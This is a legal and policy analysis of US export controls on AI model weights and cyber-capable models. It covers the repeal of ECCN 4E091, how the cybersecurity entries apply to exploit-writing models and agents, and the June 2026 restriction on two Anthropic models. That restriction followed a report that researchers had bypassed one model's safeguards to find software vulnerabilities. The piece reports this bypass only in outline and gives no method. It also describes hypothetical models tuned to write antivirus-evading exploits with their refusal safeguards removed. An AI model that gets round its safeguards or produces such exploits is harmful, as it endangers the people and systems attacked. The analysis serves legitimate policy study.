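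On the narrow reading, a general model is not specially designed to generate intrusion software. Its developer trained it to write, translate, answer questions and program, and its skill at hacking comes largely from its skill at programming, so no separate set of properties is responsible for exploits. Even if the model met the first stage of the test, the release for general-purpose software would exclude it. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, also helps to produce intrusion software, and nobody thinks 4D004 covers compilers. The United States spent two years renegotiating the entries because the first version was too broad, which also supports the narrow reading.

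On the broad reading, coverage depends on what the developer's training produced. Mythos Preview found a flaw in an operating system and wrote a working attack, which a compiler cannot do. If a developer trains a model on security tasks, tests it on exploits and restricts its release because of the results, the skill is hard to call accidental. The entry also covers software "modified" for the purpose, so a general model could come under it after extra training.

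BIS's decision to treat weights as technology also gives the broad reading some support. 4E001.c covers technology "for" the development of intrusion software and does not use the words "specially designed". A confidential manual on writing exploits would presumably qualify, and a model can provide much of the same knowledge on request. But a model also contains a great deal of other information, so it would be a stretch to say that the weights as a whole are "for" developing intrusion software.

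The narrow reading is more convincing for a model that a company sells for general use. It weakens as the developer does more to prepare a version for attacks, for example by training it on exploits and removing the safeguards that make it refuse.

### Four items under both sets

The following items are all unpublished, and the exporter is a US company.

#### A large closed model with strong cyber skill

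Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a general model, and no published model comes close to it. The model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. ECCN 4E091 would have covered the weights based on training compute alone.

The cybersecurity entries cover this model on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. Even on the broad reading, they would have changed little while 4E091 applied, because its terms were stricter.

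The choice between the two readings matters much more for a slightly smaller model. If the developer had reached the same skill with 9 × 10^25 operations, 4E091 would not have applied. On the narrow reading, the weights would have been EAR99, and the developer could have sent them to a private company in most countries without a licence, subject to the controls on prohibited recipients and uses. The most serious gap between the two sets of controls was therefore for capable general models just under the compute threshold.

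#### A small closed model tuned to write exploits

Now suppose a security company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^23

That is about half a percent of the threshold. The company then fine-tunes the model on thousands of exploits so that it can write new ones that evade antivirus software. ECCN 4E091 would not have covered the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning adds very little to the count and the examples are too small a share of the training to trigger the rule on synthetic data.

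The cybersecurity entries probably apply to this model. The company has modified it to generate intrusion software, which is close to the wording of 4D004. If weights are technology rather than software, 4E001.c is the natural entry, and the argument that the weights are "for" developing intrusion software is much stronger than it is for a general model. Either way, License Exception ACE would be available. The company could sell the model to a private security firm in Poland without a licence, but not to one in China, unless the sale was for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. It would also need a licence to sell the model to the Israeli defence ministry.

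Whether the entries cover a fine-tuned model depends partly on the purpose of the fine-tuning. IBM's small security models, which match known vulnerabilities to types of weakness, do not generate intrusion software, so they would fall outside the entries. A company might describe its model as a tool for testing whether bugs are real, but its training data and test results could show otherwise.

A company could not avoid the cybersecurity entries by starting from a published model. Those entries have no equivalent of the fine-tuning allowance in 4E091, so an exploit-writing version of an open model is a separate item unless the company publishes it too.

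#### An agent framework without weights

An agent framework is software that passes a model's commands to other programs, returns the results and keeps track of the task. Suppose a company sells a framework for penetration testing that sends exploits to target machines and controls those exploits once they are inside. The customer can connect the framework to any model.

ECCN 4E091 covered only parameters, so it could not have applied to this framework, however dangerous the framework might be with a strong model attached. The cybersecurity entries fit it well because the functions listed in 4D004 include delivering and commanding intrusion software. If the framework also contains usable encryption of the kind the encryption entries describe, the exporter classifies it under those entries instead and considers License Exception ENC.

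The result would be different for a general coding framework, such as the open-source agent that Vidoc Security used in its tests. Such a framework is not specially designed for intrusion, even though it can help a model find vulnerabilities. If the developer has published it, it is outside the EAR altogether.

BIS treats programs that are themselves intrusion software as EAR99, so an agent that sounds more dangerous can have a lighter classification. 4D004 can cover an agent that runs on the company's own server and sends exploits to a target. An agent that installs itself on the target, hides from antivirus software, steals data and writes further exploits from there appears to be intrusion software and therefore EAR99.

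#### An exploit the model has written

Suppose a customer in Brazil asks a model hosted in California to attack a test copy of a web browser, and the model returns a working exploit. ECCN 4E091 would not have applied, because the weights stayed in California and the entry covered model parameters, not exploits.

The executable exploit also falls outside the cybersecurity entries and is EAR99, whether or not it meets the full definition of intrusion software. The exception is an exploit that was built to generate, control or deliver other intrusion software and is not intrusion software itself. BIS warns that military exploits may come under the US Munitions List, which takes priority.

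The model's explanation could be more heavily controlled than its code. If the explanation describes an unpublished flaw in detail and how to get around the browser's defences, it may be technology for developing intrusion software under 4E001.c. Sending it to Brazil would then be an export, even though the model never moved. ACE would normally permit the export to a private customer in Brazil, but to one in China only if that customer was reporting the flaw to the browser's developer or qualified for another exception.

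The cybersecurity entries could apply to some answers from a hosted model, which 4E091 did not cover. This would be difficult to enforce, because the developer would have to recognise the few answers that contain controlled technology among millions a day, and know who was asking and why. It is also uncertain whether the developer or the customer would count as the exporter when the customer wrote the request and software produced the reply.

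## What was legally in force after May 2025

ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations for 18 months after the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule's withdrawal. From 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026, a developer who sent controlled weights abroad without a licence or a valid exception violated a rule that BIS had said it would not enforce. BIS then removed the entry and did not replace it with another control on weights.

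### How to tell whether a rule is in force

A US agency makes or repeals a regulation by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the Code of Federal Regulations is then updated to match. An agency can use a press release to explain how it will enforce a regulation, but not to repeal one. To find out whether 4E091 was in force on a particular day, an exporter had to check the current text of the Code, then any Federal Register rule amending it, and only then BIS's statements about enforcement. The text and its amendments determine whether the exporter needs a licence, while BIS's statements help only in judging the risk of a penalty.

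The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, is continuously updated but is not the official legal edition. On 7 August 2026, its page *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* (2026) still showed § 740.27, the exception for companies based in allied destinations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found other parts of the weights control in the version of 17 April 2026, including the licence requirement in § 742.6(a)(13) and red flag 28, the warning to cloud providers. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) reports that Commerce acknowledged the framework would stay in the Code until the department finished its rulemaking.

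### The announcement

Accounts of the announcement differ by a day because BIS issued it in two versions, a PDF dated 12 May 2025 and a web page dated 13 May. In the web version, Commerce "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it "initiated" one. "Initiated" is more accurate, since Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the repeal process.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

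BIS did not mention model weights. Kessler's instruction covered the whole rule, so BIS did not have to name 4E091 to stop enforcing it. But the omission left companies unsure whether the replacement rule would cover weights.

At the same time, BIS issued three guidance documents to warn companies about using advanced Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend, about helping to train AI models for Chinese companies, and about signs that a buyer might divert chips.

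### How lawyers read it

Law firms had to advise clients on a rule that BIS had disowned but not repealed. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) took the view that the rules in place before the AI Diffusion Rule continued to apply. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the regulations' text had not changed but concluded that 4E091 "has effectively been removed" for compliance purposes.

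Morrison Foerster was less certain. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the firm noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the weights control, and that there was no indication whether BIS would abandon it or bring it back in another form. This did not really conflict with Baker McKenzie's view, which concerned how companies could expect BIS to behave for the time being rather than what it would do next.

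In the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS said it intended to "rescind portions" of the framework and issue a more streamlined one, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). A company could not tell from this whether the weights control was among those portions. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

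On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance clarifying a chip licence requirement that dated from November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applied to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated.

### GAO's decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress can vote to disapprove it.

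GAO answered on 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. But Commerce had also told its staff not to apply the rule to anybody, and it planned no further step before that instruction took effect. GAO concluded that this refusal to enforce was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

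Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion, and GAO has accepted similar arguments before. In 2024, GAO decided that the Department of Education did not have to submit a 12-month relaxation of penalties for student-loan borrowers, because payments remained due and interest kept accruing. GAO saw Commerce's policy as more drastic, because Commerce was acting as though the rule no longer existed. GAO also cited Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

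The comparison with student loans is less clear-cut than GAO suggests, because the licence requirement also remained legally binding. But the Department of Education meant to resume penalties after a year, whereas Commerce meant to abolish the requirement.

GAO did not order BIS to enforce the rule or to repeal it. The law firm Pillsbury read the decision to mean that the rule was still in effect and that no legally valid action had exempted companies from complying. BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress and had not indicated whether it would.

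### What an exporter could rely on

Suppose a US developer sold a copy of controlled weights to a Brazilian company in September 2025 without a licence. The developer could expect BIS to take no action while Kessler's instruction stood. If BIS changed its position, the developer could argue that it had relied on an official statement, but not that the regulations had allowed the sale. As Pillsbury warned, the limitation period for export violations is five years, so BIS could in principle bring a case until September 2030, during the next presidential term.

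The customer and its suppliers also risked liability. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to use, store, service or resell an item subject to the regulations if they know it was exported in violation of them. A Brazilian cloud provider that hosted the weights could therefore have been liable if it knew they had been exported without the required licence.

A cautious developer could have kept following the rule as printed. But it would then have had to apply for a licence to sell weights to an Emirati company, and expect a refusal, while less cautious competitors made the sale without applying.

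These questions affected more companies as more models crossed the compute threshold. BIS had stopped enforcing the control just before it would have started to affect much of the industry.

BIS repealed the control effective 19 November 2026. Repealing a requirement does not ordinarily excuse earlier violations, so the sale to Brazil would still have been unlicensed. But a penalty seems very unlikely, because BIS had openly told exporters that it would not enforce the rule.

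### The repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the repeal part of an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), a type of rule that can take effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, went through all 30 pages for an investment newsletter and listed what BIS had removed. The provisions on weights were

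- ECCN 4E091 itself;
- the foreign direct product rule in § 734.9(l), which covered weights trained abroad;
- the worldwide licence requirement for weights in § 742.6;
- License Exception AIA in § 740.27, and the list of allied destinations it depended on;
- red flag 28 and the definition of "model weights".

The law firm Morrison Foerster, a better legal source than an investment newsletter, also reported that BIS had removed 4E091 and several licence exceptions. It said the repeal covered "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS kept a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for the chips themselves. US law can therefore still cover the Nvidia chips that a French developer trains on, but those chips no longer bring the resulting weights under US law through § 734.9(l).

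BIS listed no new control on weights in its summary of the rule, and neither Gayed nor Morrison Foerster reported one. A closed model trained in the United States with 3 × 10^26 operations is now EAR99, unless the cybersecurity entries cover it. Without a licence, its developer can send the weights to a private company in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi, and apparently even to an ordinary commercial company in China. The controls on embargoed countries, prohibited recipients and prohibited uses still apply, as would any individual order like the one the government issued in June 2026.

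### What BIS regulates instead

The rest of the November rule is about chips. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced chips they are not allowed to buy.

This had been possible because BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the new rule as narrowing that position. BIS controls the supply of chips to the data centre that rents them out, but it still does not treat the rental as an export.

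Under the new § 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts to provide such access after it has received the chips. BIS will review applications case by case. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

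The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

A cluster of 750 H100s is small by the standards of advanced AI. At 40 percent utilisation, it would perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second and take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could not avoid the limit by renting 750 chips in each of several linked data centres, because BIS counts them as one.

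BIS also imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with a US parent, can receive chips in these countries without a licence if the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. A third set of changes makes it harder for chip factories to show that an advanced chip made for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls.

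In its rationale, BIS warned that advanced models could support "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", as well as weapons development and disinformation. BIS had raised similar concerns when it created 4E091, but the new rule deals with only one way of acquiring a dangerous model, which is to train it on rented chips. It does much less to stop someone from running a copy of a model that another company has trained. Suppose the model has 2 trillion parameters stored in one byte each. An H100 has about 80 billion bytes of memory, so holding the weights takes

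(2 × 10^12) ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 25 chips

The model would need some additional memory while running, but the total would still be far below 750 chips.

### Whether BIS should have kept the weights control

Most of the public arguments for withdrawal were about chips. Nvidia, which Kharon names as the most prominent corporate critic of the rule, stood to lose sales from the country quotas but was much less affected by the control on weights. Kessler's objections also applied more to the quotas than to the control on weights, although governments such as Poland's had reason to resent both. BIS could have dropped the quotas and kept 4E091.

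Gayed is one of the few critics to attack the weights control directly. He calls it "central-planning overreach" because regulators would have had to police mathematical weights on servers worldwide. He was recommending Nvidia shares in the same article, but his practical point is fair, since an inspector can count chips in a data centre but not copies of a file. However, the United States already licenses other technology that exporters can send as files, including technology for developing intrusion software. Such controls work mainly because large companies obey them, and only large companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

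A better argument for withdrawal is that open models have since improved so much that 4E091 would probably have continued to control closed models weaker than open ones. BIS did not make this argument in May 2025, when it would have been harder to support.

The Biden administration defended the whole rule as necessary for national security, and Jenner & Block wrote after the announcement that the concerns behind it "remain as salient as ever". The evidence on hacking has strengthened that view. Open models still trail closed ones in cyber skill, so a private copy of the best closed model would put an attacker months ahead of anyone using an open one.

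National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that 4E091 had effectively restricted cloud providers from training advanced models for Chinese companies, and that its repeal reopened this loophole. BIS has now closed much of the loophole for data centres abroad with a new licence requirement. But the requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. Suppose a Chinese company's American subsidiary rents 100,000 chips in Oregon, trains a model and sends the weights to Shanghai. Under 4E091, sending the weights would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial. Now it may not need one, unless the recipient or the intended use is prohibited.

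None of this justifies restoring 4E091 as it stood. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from weights, but only at the right chokepoints, and a worldwide requirement triggered by training compute was a poor way to choose them. BIS had good reasons to drop that design, but it has given much less reason for having no standing control on weights. In its summary of the November rule, BIS did not separately explain why it removed the entry, even though the same administration had restricted two cyber-capable models five months earlier.

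## How the government restricted two cyber-capable models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. He relied on powers that do not depend on an entry on the control list, rather than on ECCN 4E091, which was still in the regulations but which BIS had stopped enforcing a year earlier. Those powers remained in force after 4E091 was repealed in November.

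### The powers that need no list entry

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports according to who will receive an item and what they will do with it. An overview by the Bureau of Industry and Security lists controls on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, on military users in certain countries, and on some supercomputers and chip factories. Several of these controls apply to any item subject to the EAR, so they can cover a closed model's weights even if no entry on the Commerce Control List describes them.

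Many of the controls depend on what the exporter knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (EAR § 744.22) requires a licence if the exporter knows that an item is intended for military intelligence in one of ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. But a developer that sells weights to a Malaysian company with no apparent links to military intelligence in those countries needs no licence under this section, even if the company later passes the weights to Chinese military intelligence. The control on other military users in China is narrower still, because it covers only items on a separate list.

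BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and other organisations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation the items specified in its listing. This works against known adversaries but doesn't stop companies that BIS has not named from buying. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

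Several sections of part 744 allow BIS to send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for certain exports, regardless of what it knew. The letter takes effect at once, and the company cannot complete even a shipment that is already in transit. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS must base it on a risk named in the section it uses.

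The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave Commerce a further power. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817, several departments jointly identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider whether other countries are developing a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would stop it from spreading. They must also invite public comment. Commerce then controls the technologies identified, and it may start with "interim controls", such as informing one person that they need a licence.

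Section 4817 does not cover technologies already classed as critical on certain other lists. Commerce also cannot use it to control anything Congress has exempted from the President's emergency economic powers, such as "informational materials".

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two are versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

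Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time three days later, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The letter required an individual licence before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. It did not affect lawful permanent residents, because the EAR do not count them as foreign persons.

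The letter was to stay in force until BIS revised or withdrew it. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual online system and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies as § 4817(b)(1), on interim controls, and § 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military intelligence. He did not cite ECCN 4E091. That entry was still in the Code, although *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, suggests that Commerce could not have used it because the administration had rescinded it in May 2025. It would have been of little use to Lutnick anyway, because it covered weights but not online access.

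Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Fortune also reports, citing Politico, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued with senior officials about the seriousness of the problem in several calls before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

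### Two accounts of the risk

According to a Reuters story published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter referred to an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. It did not explain how. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

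*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the finding as serious enough to make the model work as a cyber weapon, and that he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler, the head of BIS, was more restrained when he testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

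Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, said that the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic reported further tests in which less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

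Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But it named the models, so others could check the results, while the government published no evidence. If Anthropic is right, this bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new.

The officials still had reason to be concerned. Fable 5 was built on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and someone found a gap in them within days of the launch. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal bypass, meaning one that opens up a wide range of attacks, but it expected someone eventually would.

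One report gave a different explanation, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the report came from a single source. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

### How Commerce lifted the restriction

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

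Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Lutnick could change the list at any time. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place.

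The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was concerned about who could use the underlying model, since it could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the third letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on the release of current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

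Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter, but if it already thought that highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government needed to take the model away from everybody first.

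### The letter and 4E091 compared

| | ECCN 4E091 | The letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 or more training operations, with exclusions tied to published models | A finding that foreign military intelligence might obtain two named models |
| Notice | Four months between the rule and the compliance date | About 90 minutes, by Anthropic's side's account |
| Online access | No new restriction | A licence for every foreign person |
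| Foreign employees | Exempt if they were permanent employees of a company based in a listed allied destination | A licence for each, including Anthropic's own staff |
| Allies | An exception for companies based in listed allied destinations | No exception |
| Security conditions | Detailed rules for facilities storing weights under the exception | None published, though Anthropic made commitments to get the requirement lifted |
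| Ways to object | Public comments on the rule, and classification requests to BIS | A licence application, or negotiation with Commerce |

The letter was much stricter for allies than 4E091, which would have let a British bank receive a controlled model's weights without a licence if it stored them securely. Under the letter, the same bank could not use Fable 5 through a web browser in June 2026.

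Enforcing 4E091 would not have restricted the online access that worried officials. The entry's criteria also did not include safeguards, so it would have treated the weights behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 identically. The letter also treated the two models identically at first, but Lutnick was free to set terms for each, so he could treat them differently two weeks later.

The letter also lacked the special provisions for defenders in the cybersecurity entries, although defensive work was the whole purpose of Mythos 5.

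### Whether § 744.22 reaches every foreign national

Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in the ten countries. It does not expressly require the first recipient to be in one of them. Commerce could argue that a user in any country might share an account or pass on the results, so only a worldwide requirement would keep the models from Chinese intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave this fear some factual basis.

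Almost anything can be diverted, so if that possibility were enough, BIS could use a section about ten countries to restrict the export of almost any item to anyone, and the list of countries would hardly matter. "Specific exports" is also an odd way to describe every transfer of a model to every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

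Section 744.22 was a poor fit for this situation. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office, for example, needed a licence, although Canadian citizenship does not suggest a link to Russian military intelligence. The section also directs BIS to review applications under a presumption of denial. That policy is sensible for an intelligence agency in Moscow, but not for people whose help Anthropic may have needed to repair the safeguards.

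BIS could have defended a narrower letter more easily. It might have required a licence for users in the ten countries, or for customers who showed signs of links to those countries' armed forces. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, so such a letter would have added little to the formal restrictions, but it could have required better checks.

### Whether Commerce could skip the process in § 4817

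The other legal ground has a procedural problem. Section 4817(b)(1) authorises controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires several departments to take part and the public to have a chance to comment. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass it (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

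Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. He said none was required because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. This may well be true of letters under part 744, but it does not answer the question about § 4817. Commerce's best reply would be that Congress provided for interim controls so the government could act quickly, and that requiring a full public process first would make them pointless. The statute's text weighs against this argument, since interim controls are one of the ways to control a technology that has already been identified.

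Reuters cited an export control expert who said Commerce had never used this power before, so there was no established practice to settle the point.

The unrepealed 4E091 may have caused a further difficulty. Section 4817 excludes technologies that already count as "critical" under the law on foreign investment, including items on the Commerce Control List for reasons of regional stability. BIS had listed 4E091 for that reason. If the weights of the two models fell under 4E091, they were arguably outside § 4817 until BIS removed the entry in November.

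### Whether online use is an export

The legal ground for restricting ordinary users was even weaker. A deemed export requires a release of the technology, but a user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. The Harvard Law Review essay also cites BIS's 2016 statement that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

BIS had also long held that letting customers use software remotely is not an export. Its advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

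The House of Representatives seemed to share this view of the law. In January 2026, it voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access "in addition to" exports, reexports and transfers, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Congressman Mike Lawler, said that existing controls did not apply to remote access, according to his office's *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026). The bill was still pending in June. One chamber's vote is not strong evidence of what an earlier law means, but it is awkward for Commerce that so many members thought a new power was needed.

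Commerce might have pointed to distillation, since Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies train their own models on its models' answers. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. However, the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can reverse engineer it. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so the argument might justify limiting heavy use or banning rival developers, but not requiring a licence for a student in Toronto who asks for help with an essay.

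Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers could be controlled technology, because the EAR define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. An unpublished explanation of how to develop an exploit might qualify under the cybersecurity entries. But that would support controlling only those answers, and the letter covered every answer, including harmless ones such as recipes. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

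The letter had its strongest legal basis where it covered the weights themselves. If Anthropic had sent a copy abroad, or let a foreign employee work directly with the weights, it would have transferred technology in the ordinary sense. If a court had accepted only this part of the letter, customers would not have been affected.

Anthropic had some possible defences. The Harvard Law Review essay mentions the exclusion for published software, but this defence seems weak because the public could use Fable 5 but couldn't obtain a copy. Anthropic may have a stronger claim that the model or its answers are informational materials. The essay describes the protection of such materials as a limit on economic sanctions but not on export controls. However, § 4817 contains the same limit. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI model qualifies as informational material.

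On 23 June, a customer asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. That Act exempts export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce acted entirely outside its legal authority or violated the Constitution. Commerce lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what the company wanted the court to undo.

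### The case for acting quickly

A public rule would have come far too late if the bypass had been as serious as officials feared. Fable 5 was already available to a huge number of people, and an attacker who learned of the technique could have used it immediately. Lutnick imposed, narrowed and withdrew the restriction in 18 days, while BIS took 18 months to repeal 4E091 after announcing that it would.

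Hoefer argues that critics dismiss the case for early action too easily, because nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread. This is truer of weights than of a hosted model. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off or change its safeguards at any time, and did both. But it could not take back any exploit that someone had already obtained, so a short suspension during an investigation is easier to justify than a long one.

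The letter was also more targeted than a compute threshold in some ways. It let Commerce respond to a specific weakness, clear organisations it trusted, and lift the requirement once it was satisfied with the fix. A rule written in advance would have had to anticipate all of this. When a Republican member of the same committee questioned the agency's approach, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

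But speed alone does not explain why the order was so broad. Commerce could have suspended public access to Fable 5 and let the partners keep Mythos 5, which is close to what it allowed two weeks later.

### Secrecy, competitors and defenders

The government never published the letter or explained the evidence behind it. Other developers could not tell what kind of bypass would bring them the same treatment, or how to avoid it. Spencer Fane notes that the letter of 30 June set no criteria for imposing the requirement again and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The testing sounded much less voluntary in July, when Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they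 did not follow that path.

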